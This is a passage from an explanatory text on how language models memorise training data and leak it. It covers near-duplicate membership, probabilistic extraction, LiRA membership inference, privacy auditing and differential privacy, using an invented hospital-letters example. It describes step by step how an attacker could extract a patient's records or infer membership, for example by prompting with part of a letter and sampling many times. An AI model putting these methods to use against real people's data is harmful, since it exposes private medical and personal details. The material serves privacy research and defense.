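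### Can a model complete a text it never saw?

Near-duplicates also make it hard to decide whether a text was in the training data. Researchers often look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, studied a definition under which a text is a member of the training data if at least one of its n-grams occurs there. If n is the length of the text, only an exact copy makes it a member, but a smaller n also catches partial matches.

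In one study, researchers trained models on about 34 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

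Some of the examples came from a genealogy website that uses the same wording for different surnames. Two of them contain the same questions about a family's origin and coat of arms, one for the Irish McSweeneys and the other for the English Ragsdales. Even after the researchers deleted the McSweeney passage, a model could presumably take the name from the prompt and the rest from other families' pages. Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen sequences that the new model still completed, and found some for each sequence.

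*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B. The text the model could complete included many software licences and other standard passages, which tend to exist in several slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues also tried a much stricter filter, which removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence. It discarded about 31 per cent of the training text, but a model trained on the rest still completed about 1 per cent of the targets. More of the completed targets were now predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

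In a second experiment, the researchers taught models a text without ever showing them a long run of it. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a news article, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Some versions had random tokens in place of real ones, and others had random capital letters, which change how words split into tokens. After fine-tuning on versions with about half of the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original text exactly. Cutting the text into separate 25-token pieces mostly failed to teach it.

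Mosaic memory makes this less surprising. If a copy with half its tokens replaced counts as 0.19 of an exact copy, a thousand of them count as about 190, though the two experiments used different models and training methods. Together, the damaged versions also contained the whole text, because Liu and colleagues needed the original to make them. Something similar could happen by accident if a hospital scanned the same letter several times and the software misread different words each time.

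### Membership within a tolerance

Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues counted sequences as absent even when near-duplicates remained in the training data. In their view, a model that has seen a near-duplicate has seen the content, so completing the sequence is evidence of memorisation after all. They therefore define membership using a measure of distance d, such as the number of token edits, and a tolerance ε. For a sequence s,

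membership(s) = 1 if the training data contain a sequence y of the same length with d(y, s) ≤ ε

membership(s) = 0 otherwise

When ε is 0, s counts as present only if the training data contains an exact copy. When ε is 5, s also counts as present if a training sequence of the same length is within five edits of it.

The objection is convincing for the 40 per cent result, because Liu and colleagues had deleted only exact copies and themselves found near-duplicates. It is weaker for the 1 per cent result. Nine edits to a 50-token sequence leave at least 41 tokens unchanged, in at most ten pieces, so at least one piece must have five or more tokens. The strict filter should therefore have removed every near-duplicate within nine edits. Anything the model could still complete must come from looser similarities or from patterns it could predict anyway. Cooper and colleagues' comparison with unseen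 text is designed to detect such predictable patterns.

Both sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues show that no single n gives a reliable definition of membership, and that deleting a text and retraining may not stop a model from producing it. They do not show that models recite long, unpredictable texts with no related text in their training data, and they report no such case in the deletion experiment. An early draft shown in Liu's slides, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), describes completion as strong evidence that a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues show why researchers have to rule out near-duplicates before calling such a completion a false alarm. In their own work, the one supposedly new Wikipedia passage that their model completed over 50 tokens turned out not to be new.

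Their definition also avoids the problem of groups, because it depends only on whether anything in the training data is close to one chosen text. But it can't show whose text the model learned from. If a model completes the McSweeney passage, the training data may have contained only the Ragsdale version. A model that completes a sentence about one patient might have learned it from another patient's letter.

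Someone still has to choose the distance measure and the tolerance. "HIV test positive" and "HIV test negative" differ by one word, while two sentences about the same diagnosis may share almost no words. In his slides, Liu also asks whether a paraphrase or a Chinese translation should count as the same text. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to design a measure of meaning that distinguishes memorisation from a model's general ability to predict text.

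If the patient with the rare diagnosis asks for the diagnosis to be removed from the training data, a wide tolerance is safer because the hospital needs to find all seven letters. But a narrow tolerance is safer for checking whether ten people share a sentence, since a wide one could count nine patients with negative HIV tests and one with a positive test as sharing the same sentence.

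## Why is a model's output not a released record?

A hospital can count exact copies, near-duplicates and patients in its own letters, but an attacker usually sees only the text the model generates. When the hospital releases a table, everyone gets the same rows, and the hospital can check all of them beforehand. It can't check a model's outputs this way, because they don't exist until someone prompts the model. What a user gets depends on the prompt, how the software picks tokens and how many times the user tries.

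### The attacker chooses the quasi-identifiers

A hospital decides which attributes in a table are quasi-identifiers before releasing the table. With a language model, any text can serve as a prompt, so anything an attacker knows about a patient can act as a quasi-identifier.

Suppose a patient's former husband has the first page of her discharge letter and wants to know what was on the second. He can type in the first page and let the model continue. An insurer might have only her name and date of birth. These invented figures show how much the prompt could matter for the sentence about the rare diagnosis:

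| Prompt | Chance of the sentence in one attempt | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient" | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% |
| Her name and date of birth | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The first page of her letter | 40% | almost 100% |

The sentence has a document count of 1 in every row. The hospital could hide her from her former husband the way a k-anonymous table would only if at least k patients had letters with the same first page.

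A prompt can also contain most of the answer. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often this explains apparent leaks. They collected email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the web text used to train mGPT, a family of multilingual models. They gave each model the 100 tokens before each address or number and always took the most probable next token. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers.

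For the phone numbers that the largest model completed, the overlap between prompt and answer averaged 85 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the others. Many of these prompts contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. When the prompt gave a person's name and asked for an email address, about 80 per cent of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name in an obvious way. With strong enough clues, the models also completed contact details not in their training data.

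Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how much personal information models memorise. This is convincing for fax numbers and name-based addresses, but their figures may be too low for current systems, because they tested old models and always took the most probable token, which misses a lot of memorised text. A strong clue also doesn't rule out memorisation, and an attacker who had only the fax number still learns the phone number.

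### The risk grows with each attempt

In a k-anonymous table with k at 10, an attacker has at most a one in ten chance of picking the right record, and reading the table again doesn't change this. A model can generate a different answer every time. If p is the generation probability of a sequence after a given prompt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)^n

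Here is the result for two values of p, next to the table's fixed limit:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with k = 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model with p = 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% | almost 100% |
| Model with p = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If p is 0.001, the risk of extracting the sequence in one attempt is a hundredth of the 0.1 risk for a record in the table. Over 106 independent attempts, the chance of extracting it at least once exceeds 0.1.

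Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed reporting extraction as the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen probability of success. They compare the n attempts to an anonymity set of size n that conceals the true training example. The comparison partly holds, since a sequence with p at 0.1 is somewhat like one record among ten. But an attacker can keep drawing from this set and can sometimes recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues point out, for example, that people can check phone and credit card numbers by other means.

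An attacker who could check candidates could also check all ten records in the table. But the hospital sets k for every record before the release, whereas p changes with the sequence and the prompt, and n depends on how many times the attacker is willing to query the model. The hospital could cap n by limiting queries, as Hayes and colleagues suggest, but not if it published the model itself.

How much training text can be extracted also depends on how the software picks tokens. Hayes and colleagues tested models from the open Pythia family on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in their training data. When the 2.8-billion-parameter model always took the most probable token, it completed 1.3 per cent of the passages. When it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens, up to 9.04 per cent were extractable with enough attempts.

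In one example from a larger Pythia model, the correct token was the most probable for each of the first 36 tokens of the passage, but only the second most probable for the 37th. Always choosing the most probable token therefore never reproduced the passage. Sampling reproduced it with a probability of 16.2 per cent, or about once in six attempts.

Sampling can be safer than always taking the most probable token if only a few attempts are made. The 2.8-billion-parameter model needed more than 17 attempts per passage before 1.3 per cent of the passages had an even chance of appearing. The choice of method can also change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B completed more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B when both always took the most probable token, but fewer when both sampled.

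*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also applies the formula to models that fill in tokens over a series of steps instead of generating them from left to right. It calculates p by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where that token is filled in.

### Which records could an output have come from?

An attacker who asks which records in a k-anonymous table could belong to a neighbour gets a definite answer, namely the k or more records in the neighbour's class. The same question often has no useful answer for a model's output, such as a sentence the model generates about the illness of a patient called Maria Keller when an attacker asks about her.

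The model may have memorised a sentence from a woman's letter. If no other letter contains that sentence, it matches only her, and even if 30 letters contain it, an attacker's prompt may still connect it to her.

The sentence may instead be predictable from general knowledge. If the attacker mentions that she takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, the model will probably answer that she has diabetes. Perhaps 600 of the hospital's letters match this answer, but the model would have given it without training on any of them, so the 600 patients are not a group that hides her. The answer can still be correct and harm her. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which large models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy.

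The sentence may also be a false mixture that combines Keller's name with a second patient's diagnosis and a third patient's admission date. No letter matches it, so its document count is zero, even though its details come from three people's records. An attacker who believes it will be wrong about Keller, but Keller may still be harmed. The other two patients' details have leaked, but without their names.

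The word-pair model in the previous section produced a mixture like this when it attributed another patient's epilepsy to a pilot. Large models also get personal details wrong, and Staufer notes that they may invent attributes when the prompt contains too little to identify someone. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) prints GPT-2 XL samples containing email addresses, only some of which were in the researchers' training data. Some of the others may also be real, because GPT-2 had already trained on millions of web pages. These examples show how hard it is to tell real details from invented ones, but they don't show how often a model would blend several patients' records.

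### Separating memorised text from predictable text

The hospital could search its letters for the sentence about Keller, but finding it there would not show whether the model had memorised it or could have predicted it anyway. Cooper and colleagues address this by comparing Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2's training data with newer ones. They found that prediction could explain about 24 per cent of the apparent extraction of ten-token endings.

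They then replaced the yes-or-no check for an exact match with a probability threshold. They calculated the probability the model gave to the true ending of each of the 5,000 new passages, and used the fifth highest as the threshold. A training passage counts as memorised only if its true ending has a higher probability than that. An unseen passage of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere when added to the 5,000, so the chance of wrongly counting it as memorised is at most 5 in 5,001, or about 0.1 per cent.

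| Length of ending | Training passages completed exactly | Threshold | Passages memorised, minus expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

A model can often predict a short ending without having memorised it, so only near-certainty counts as evidence of memorisation. For a 50-token ending, a probability of one in 100,000 is already higher than the model gives nearly all unseen text. Longer endings therefore reveal more memorisation, although the model reproduces them less often.

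The same comparison shows when a prompt supplies the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages word for word. It repeated 70.1 per cent of training passages and 70.6 per cent of new ones, so its success was not evidence of memorisation.

The method needs comparison text that is new and similar to the training text. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 new passages contained older text. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest probability, removing these passages raised the estimate for 50-token endings from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent. Old text among the new passages therefore makes the test too strict. The test would be too lenient if the new passages were harder to predict than the training text.

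Hayes and colleagues made a looser comparison of this sort between the Enron emails and 10,000 emails the model had not seen, taken from a dataset for testing spam filters. They found that 4.4 per cent of the Enron passages had at least a 90 per cent chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent of the unseen ones. The gap is large, but the two collections may also differ in how predictable their emails are. A hospital could make a closer comparison by using letters that the same doctors wrote from the same templates after training ended.

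### Memorised but almost never generated

Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* and three other books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. For overlapping windows throughout both books in each pair, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. They set the threshold for the older book at the highest probability in the newer one, rounded up to a power of ten. They left out quotations from earlier sources, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

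| Book | Threshold | Share memorised | Share at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | One passage | At most one passage |

The thresholds are tiny because each is a product of 50 probabilities. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ typically has about 0.38 per token, which is high for a novel the model has never seen. To have a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts, a passage needs a total probability of about 0.00003, or about 0.81 per token. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* lies between these two levels, so only 12.3 per cent of it is likely to appear word for word within that many attempts.

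The last column of the table shows that most of the memorised text passes its threshold by a wide margin. These thresholds are less rigorous than the one for Wikipedia, because each comes from a single later book and has no known error rate. The results also vary greatly between books, even though all of them were in the training data. The training data probably also contained extra copies of the more famous books and quotations from them, but the study does not test this.

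### Why a failed extraction does not show safety

Suppose an auditor gives the hospital's model the first page of a letter 1,000 times, and the diagnosis never appears. The auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that p, the chance of the diagnosis appearing on any one attempt, is below about 0.003, because at that value 1,000 attempts would still all fail 5 per cent of the time. If p were 0.0003, the auditor would probably see nothing, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the diagnosis at least once.

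An auditor who can see the model's probabilities could calculate p directly, but only for one prompt and one way of picking tokens. Beam search, for example, keeps several promising partial continuations at every step instead of just one. Cooper and colleagues used it on *The Da Vinci Code*, with roughly as much computation per passage as drawing 20 samples. It recovered exact text that would be unlikely to appear in 100,000 random samples, and this text covered 1.8 per cent of the novel.

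Cooper and colleagues therefore treat their test as one-sided. A probability above the threshold is evidence that the model memorised a passage, but a lower one is not evidence against memorisation, because another prompt or method might still extract the passage. Checking a table is much simpler, because once an auditor has counted the records in every class, no further query can make a class smaller.

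### Text that is almost word for word

An auditor who looks only for exact matches can also miss an output that differs from the letter by a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by adding up the probabilities of continuations within five token edits of the true text. Membership for near-duplicates is based on the same idea of a tolerance.

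A passage has too many near-matches to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with at most two tokens replaced. Random sampling is also slow. If the near-matches have a total probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and reliably estimating a total of 0.001 takes about 100,000. The researchers instead used beam search to find up to 800 likely continuations of each passage, and added up the probabilities of those within five edits. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, because the search may miss some variants.

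In a single attempt, an attacker had a 0.143 probability of getting Llama 1 13B to output one passage from *The Great Gatsby* verbatim. The probability was at least 0.716 when near-matches were included.

They also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. For sampling, they counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001:

| Method | Exact text | Within five edits |
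|---|---|---|
| Always taking the most probable token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most common test checks whether a model reproduces a passage exactly when it picks the most probable token at each step. This test would find fewer than a quarter of the passages revealed by sampling and allowing small differences. The rates for Wikipedia text written after the training data was collected stayed close to zero, so predictable wording can't explain much of the increase.

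The gap between exact and near-exact extraction can be wider for larger models. Counting near-matches made 1,606 more passages from *The Great Gatsby* extractable from Llama 2 70B, compared with 76 more from the 7-billion-parameter version. For 80.3 per cent of the 1,606, the exact text had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most probable. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and may come from different editions of the novel.

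A hospital that tested only for the exact sentence about a rare diagnosis could measure a probability of zero for a model that often generates the sentence with different punctuation. But a near-match could give the attacker the opposite of what the doctor wrote, since deleting one word turns "no sign of cancer" into "sign of cancer".

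## Can a minimum count limit membership inference?

An attacker who already has a patient's letter can sometimes harm the patient just by finding out that the hospital trained a model on it. A minimum count would have to limit that risk too, even if the model never generates any of the letter.

### One letter more or less

Carlini and colleagues treat membership inference as a choice between two worlds. In one, the hospital trained its model on a collection that includes the letter, and in the other, on a similar collection without it. Each world could have produced many different models, because the other letters and the order of training vary. The attacker has one model and must judge which world it came from. If the letter made no difference to the models, no attacker could do better than guess.

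k-anonymity makes no promise about this. Its 1/k limit applies to an attacker who knows that the target is in the table, so it can't hide what it assumes the attacker knows. The table from the HIV drug trial described earlier was 5-anonymous and still revealed who had taken part. δ-presence does limit this risk, but it needs a known population and a fixed release, and a model produces new output for every query.

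The effect of a minimum count depends on how the two worlds differ. Suppose ten patients' letters each contain the same sentence once:

| What the attacker wants to know | Copies in the first world | Copies in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| Did the hospital train on this patient's letter? | 10 | 9 |
| Did the hospital train on this sentence at all? | 10 | 0 |

More copies of a sentence usually make it harder to tell whether a particular patient's letter was in the training data, because each letter has less effect on the model. They also make it easier to tell whether the sentence itself was there, because the model learns it better. A high person count can therefore give a patient some protection against membership inference that it can't give against extraction.

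But a strict minimum of ten can undo this protection. If ten patients' letters share a sentence and one letter is removed, the filter deletes the other nine copies, so an attacker only has to distinguish ten copies from none. An attacker who knows that the other nine patients are in the data could then infer that the tenth is too if the model appears to have been trained on the sentence.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

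The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so the attacker flags any text with a low loss. This works badly because some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, it was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

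Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, estimates what the loss on each text would be in both worlds. For a language model, it works like this:

1. The attacker collects texts similar to the training data and trains many reference models on random samples of them. Half of these models train on the target text and half do not.
2. The attacker records each reference model's loss on the target text, which gives one set of losses for each world.
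3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each set, using its mean μ and variance σ².
4. The attacker measures the real model's loss on the text, s, and calculates how much better it fits one curve than the other:

Λ = p(s | μ_in, σ²_in) / p(s | μ_out, σ²_out)

5. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the model trained on the text. The threshold comes from texts known to be absent, so the attacker can choose the false-positive rate.

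Here are two invented examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for every curve:

| Text | Mean loss without the letter | Mean loss with it | Loss in the hospital's model | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentence | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Sentence about a rare diagnosis | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 20 |

The simple attack would flag the template sentence because its loss is much lower. LiRA finds almost no evidence of membership in that sentence, because its loss would be about the same if the model had trained on one letter fewer. The rare sentence is hard to predict whether or not the hospital trained on the letter, but its observed loss is 20 times as likely if it did. An attacker who began with a 10 per cent suspicion should now be about 69 per cent sure. If the initial suspicion was one in a thousand, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 2 per cent, so anyone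 searching a whole town for patients needs a much higher threshold.

Training the reference models takes a lot of compute, although one set can be used for many target texts. A version that needs less compute trains them all without the target and checks whether the real model's loss on it is suspiciously low. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack that uses only a model's outputs at very low false-positive rates.

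### Why early attacks on language models did little better than chance

Training hundreds of large language models is rarely affordable, so researchers first tried cheaper methods. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five of these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They reported the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6.

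They suggest two main reasons. The first is that models of this kind are trained about once on an enormous amount of text, so each document leaves little trace. The second is that the texts from outside the training data overlapped heavily with those inside it. In medical papers, on average 41 per cent of the seven-word runs in an outside text also occurred somewhere in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only outside texts with little overlap, the AUC of the simple loss attack on these papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780. But the two groups then differed in more than membership, so the higher figure overstates how well the attack detects membership.

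The same problem explains some earlier successes. Several studies had compared training texts with text written after the training data ended. When Duan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles, the best attack's score on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. Much of that increase probably came from recognising newer topics and vocabulary. The attacks also classified training texts as absent from the training data when a few words were replaced, which adds to the doubt about what should count as the same text.

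### Strong attacks at scale

These results left open whether the models were hard to attack or the attacks were too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to one billion parameters. For each experiment, they drew a pool of web texts and trained every model on a random half, so the texts a model had and had not been trained on differed only by chance. Most of the attacks used 128 reference models.

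When models were trained for one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA reached an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699. That is clearly better than chance but modest for an attacker who can copy the training method and train 128 models. The result suggests that both explanations were partly right.

The attack was more successful when training was less typical. Its AUC against a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. In another test, which kept the total amount of training text the same, the AUC against a smaller model was 0.620 after one pass over the full collection and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Every text in a hospital's collection could therefore have a document count of 1 and still become easier to detect with each pass.

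Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the attack would classify a text the same way if training were repeated. They trained 127 models on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random order. The AUC stayed at about 0.752, but the classifications of many individual texts changed. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the results for 18.4 per cent of training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the models. One likely cause is that models partly forget texts they saw early in training.

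Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict on such a text isn't reliable evidence about it. That seems too strong if it means the attacker has learned nothing. At the same setting, only about 0.03 per cent of texts outside the training data had coin-flip verdicts, so a flag is still evidence of membership. Because of this instability, a patient's exposure depends partly on luck. An audit of one model could miss a letter that the attack would find after the next training run.

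Detection also predicted extraction poorly. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently identified as one model's training data, 713 were. Yet given the first 50 tokens, the model's probability of generating the next 50 was at most about 0.7 per cent for any of them and below 10⁻⁴³ for most. A rule that prevented extraction would therefore not necessarily prevent membership inference.

### Averages hide the most exposed patients

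An AUC of 0.6 describes an attack's performance on the average text, which can differ from its performance on rare records. Suppose 1 per cent of the hospital's letters describe rare illnesses, and an attack can detect half of these but does no better than guessing on the rest. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, its overall true-positive rate is about 0.6 per cent. The AUC would be barely above 0.5, but the true-positive rate would be about six times what guessing achieves, which is at least suspicious.

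Even that measure can miss a serious leak. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a system that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anybody else. With 10,000 people in the data, the attacker identifies 0.01 per cent of them. Adding another 90,000 people would lower the figure to 0.001 per cent, but the same person would be just as exposed. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend testing the records most likely to leak. When they did this for five privacy defences on image classifiers and adapted the attack to each defence, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had.

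Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, looked for such worst cases in text. They took ordinary messages, added one secret token to the end of each, and mixed them into a collection of conversations used for fine-tuning. The models saw each of these test strings about once. The attack was the simple one based on loss, without reference models. These are the shares it detected in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

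| How the researchers chose the secret token | Test strings detected |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.2% |
| The model itself found it unlikely | 7.2% |
| Among the rarest in the collection | 15.0% |
| Unlikely to follow the token before it | 19.2% |
| New token that occurs nowhere else | 49.6% |

The model stores a separate row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a token occurs in only one test string, training on that string changes that token's row in a way that no other text does, which makes the string easy to recognise.

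All of these strings appeared in the same number of documents, yet the share detected varied almost twelvefold. A minimum count for words would have removed the new tokens, so the result is some evidence for the word filter that Boutet and colleagues tested. That minimum might not have removed the unlikely pairs, because both tokens in a pair may be common.

The highest figure is a worst case that real letters will rarely match, because a tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) usually breaks an unusual surname into pieces that other words share. The fine-tuning also trained the models to predict only the secret token, and the attack became much weaker on smaller models when they had to predict the whole message. Still, Panda and colleagues make a good case that developers who insert random strings to measure how much a model can reveal will underestimate it.

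### Checking guesses about text that occurs once

Membership inference can also help an attacker extract text. The attacker generates several possible endings for a passage, then uses a membership score to choose among them or to check the best guess. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* tests both uses on GPT-Neo 1.3B, with 1,000 passages that each occur once in the training data.

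The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated 20 possible endings. Choosing the most probable ending recovered the exact text for 50.8 per cent of passages. Choosing with the best of the more elaborate membership scores raised this to only 51.0 per cent.

Scores were more useful for checking whether the chosen ending was correct. The best score identified 40.9 per cent of the correct endings while accepting 5 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 37.2 per cent for plain probability. This task is easier than the one Hayes and colleagues set, because the attacker compares real endings with the model's own mistakes rather than with other people's genuine text.

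The success rate was about half for text with a document count of 1, but the passages chosen for the benchmark were fairly easy to extract. Some may also have near-copies that an exact count misses. The rate for a typical letter could therefore be much lower.

The same study also fine-tuned two newer models on 14,500 ordinary emails from Enron and 2,000 more that contained phone numbers. It repeated each of the 2,000 between one and five times and made three passes over the data. Given the text before a number, the models completed it correctly this often:

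| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

A minimum document count of five would have kept only the emails in the last column, whose numbers were the easiest to extract. The rates for single emails may be too high, because the Enron emails are public and the models could have been trained on some of the numbers already. The same number may also appear in several emails from one sender.

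### Ten copies from one person or from ten

The Enron experiment varies the number of copies, as do the experiments in which Wei and colleagues inserted text into *Hubble*'s training data. None of these experiments varies the number of people the copies belong to, so they can't show whether a minimum person count works better than a minimum document count.

A direct test would compare two sets of models, using the same sentence and the same number of copies, ten, for both. In the training data, all ten copies would be in one patient's letters for the first set and spread over ten patients' letters for the second. Researchers could then run LiRA twice, once to infer whether the sentence was in the training data and once to infer whether a particular patient's letters were.

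The first attack would probably do about equally well on both sets, because training doesn't depend on which patient each copy came from. Any difference would have to come from the words around the sentence. The second attack should detect the lone patient more easily, because removing that patient removes all ten copies. If so, a minimum count of people would hide patients better than a minimum count of copies, but it would not hide the sentence any better.

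Even then, the attacker can combine evidence from several sentences. Panda and colleagues cite work in which attacks that combined several texts from one user posed a greater threat than attacks on single texts. Suppose a patient's letters contain 40 sentences, each shared with at least nine other patients, and the model's loss on each is 1.1 times as likely if the patient is in the data as if they are not. If the sentences provide independent evidence, the combined ratio is 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45. Real sentences from one patient are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but every sentence could pass a minimum person count of ten while the letters together revealed that the patient was in the data.

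## Does differential privacy give the bound that counting does not?

Differential privacy can limit leakage in a way that a minimum count can't, because it restricts the training procedure. A minimum count only restricts what goes into the training data, and the hospital can still train on that data in any way.

### A limit on what one unit can change

Take two collections of letters, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra unit of data, such as a letter. Let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every S,

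P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε requires the two collections to give more similar results, and δ lets a probability exceed the main limit by a small amount. The procedure that stores every letter fails this test because it reveals a letter with probability 1 when it is in the collection and almost never otherwise.

The definition limits membership inference directly. If S is the set of models that an attacker would flag as trained on a given letter, the attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε at 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can correctly flag more than about 0.74 per cent of training letters. Ignoring δ, an attacker who is initially 10 per cent sure that a letter was in the training data can become at most 45 per cent sure.

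### Limiting each gradient and adding noise

The usual way to train a model privately is an algorithm called DP-SGD, which Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, describe as the standard method. At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of texts and computes a gradient for each one, meaning the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that would make that text more probable. DP-SGD alters this step in two ways:

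1. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
2. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every parameter's total.

If gᵢ is the gradient of text i and B is the batch size, the model moves by an amount based on

(1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/length of gᵢ) + noise)

If the clipping limit C is 1, a template letter with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full effect, while a letter about a rare diagnosis with a gradient of length 20 loses 95 per cent of its effect. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether either letter was in the batch.

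Each step still reveals a little, so the hospital has to track the total. The simplest rule, stated in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), is to add up the ε and δ of all the steps. A thousand steps at 0.01 each would give an ε of 10. Accounting methods used in practice give smaller totals, partly because each batch is a random sample. Li, Qardaji and Su prove in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) that running a private procedure on a random tenth of the data reduces both e^ε − 1 and δ to a tenth. An ε of 0.69 therefore falls to about 0.095.

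Once training ends, nothing anyone does with the model, including prompting and sampling, can weaken the guarantee unless they use the original letters again. This property is called post-processing.

### Revealing a nine-digit number

Suppose one letter contains a random nine-digit patient number that appears nowhere else. An attacker prompts the model and gets one sampled output. If the hospital had trained without that letter, the output could match the number only by luck, with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ averaged over all possible numbers. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, training on the letter can raise this to at most

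e² × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

More attempts help the attacker much less than against an ordinary model. A million outputs give at most a million guesses. If the model had not been trained on the letter, the probability that any of them would succeed would be at most 0.001. Training on the letter can raise that probability to about 0.0074. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for attackers who choose each prompt in response to earlier outputs.

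Now suppose that m units contain the same number. Removing them one at a time gives a chain of m comparisons, each of which can cost another factor of e^ε and another δ. The result, known as group privacy, is

P(reveal, with all m units) ≤ e^(mε) × P(reveal, with none) + m × e^((m − 1)ε) × δ

| Units containing the number | Highest probability the formula allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000075% |
| 5 | 0.0024% |
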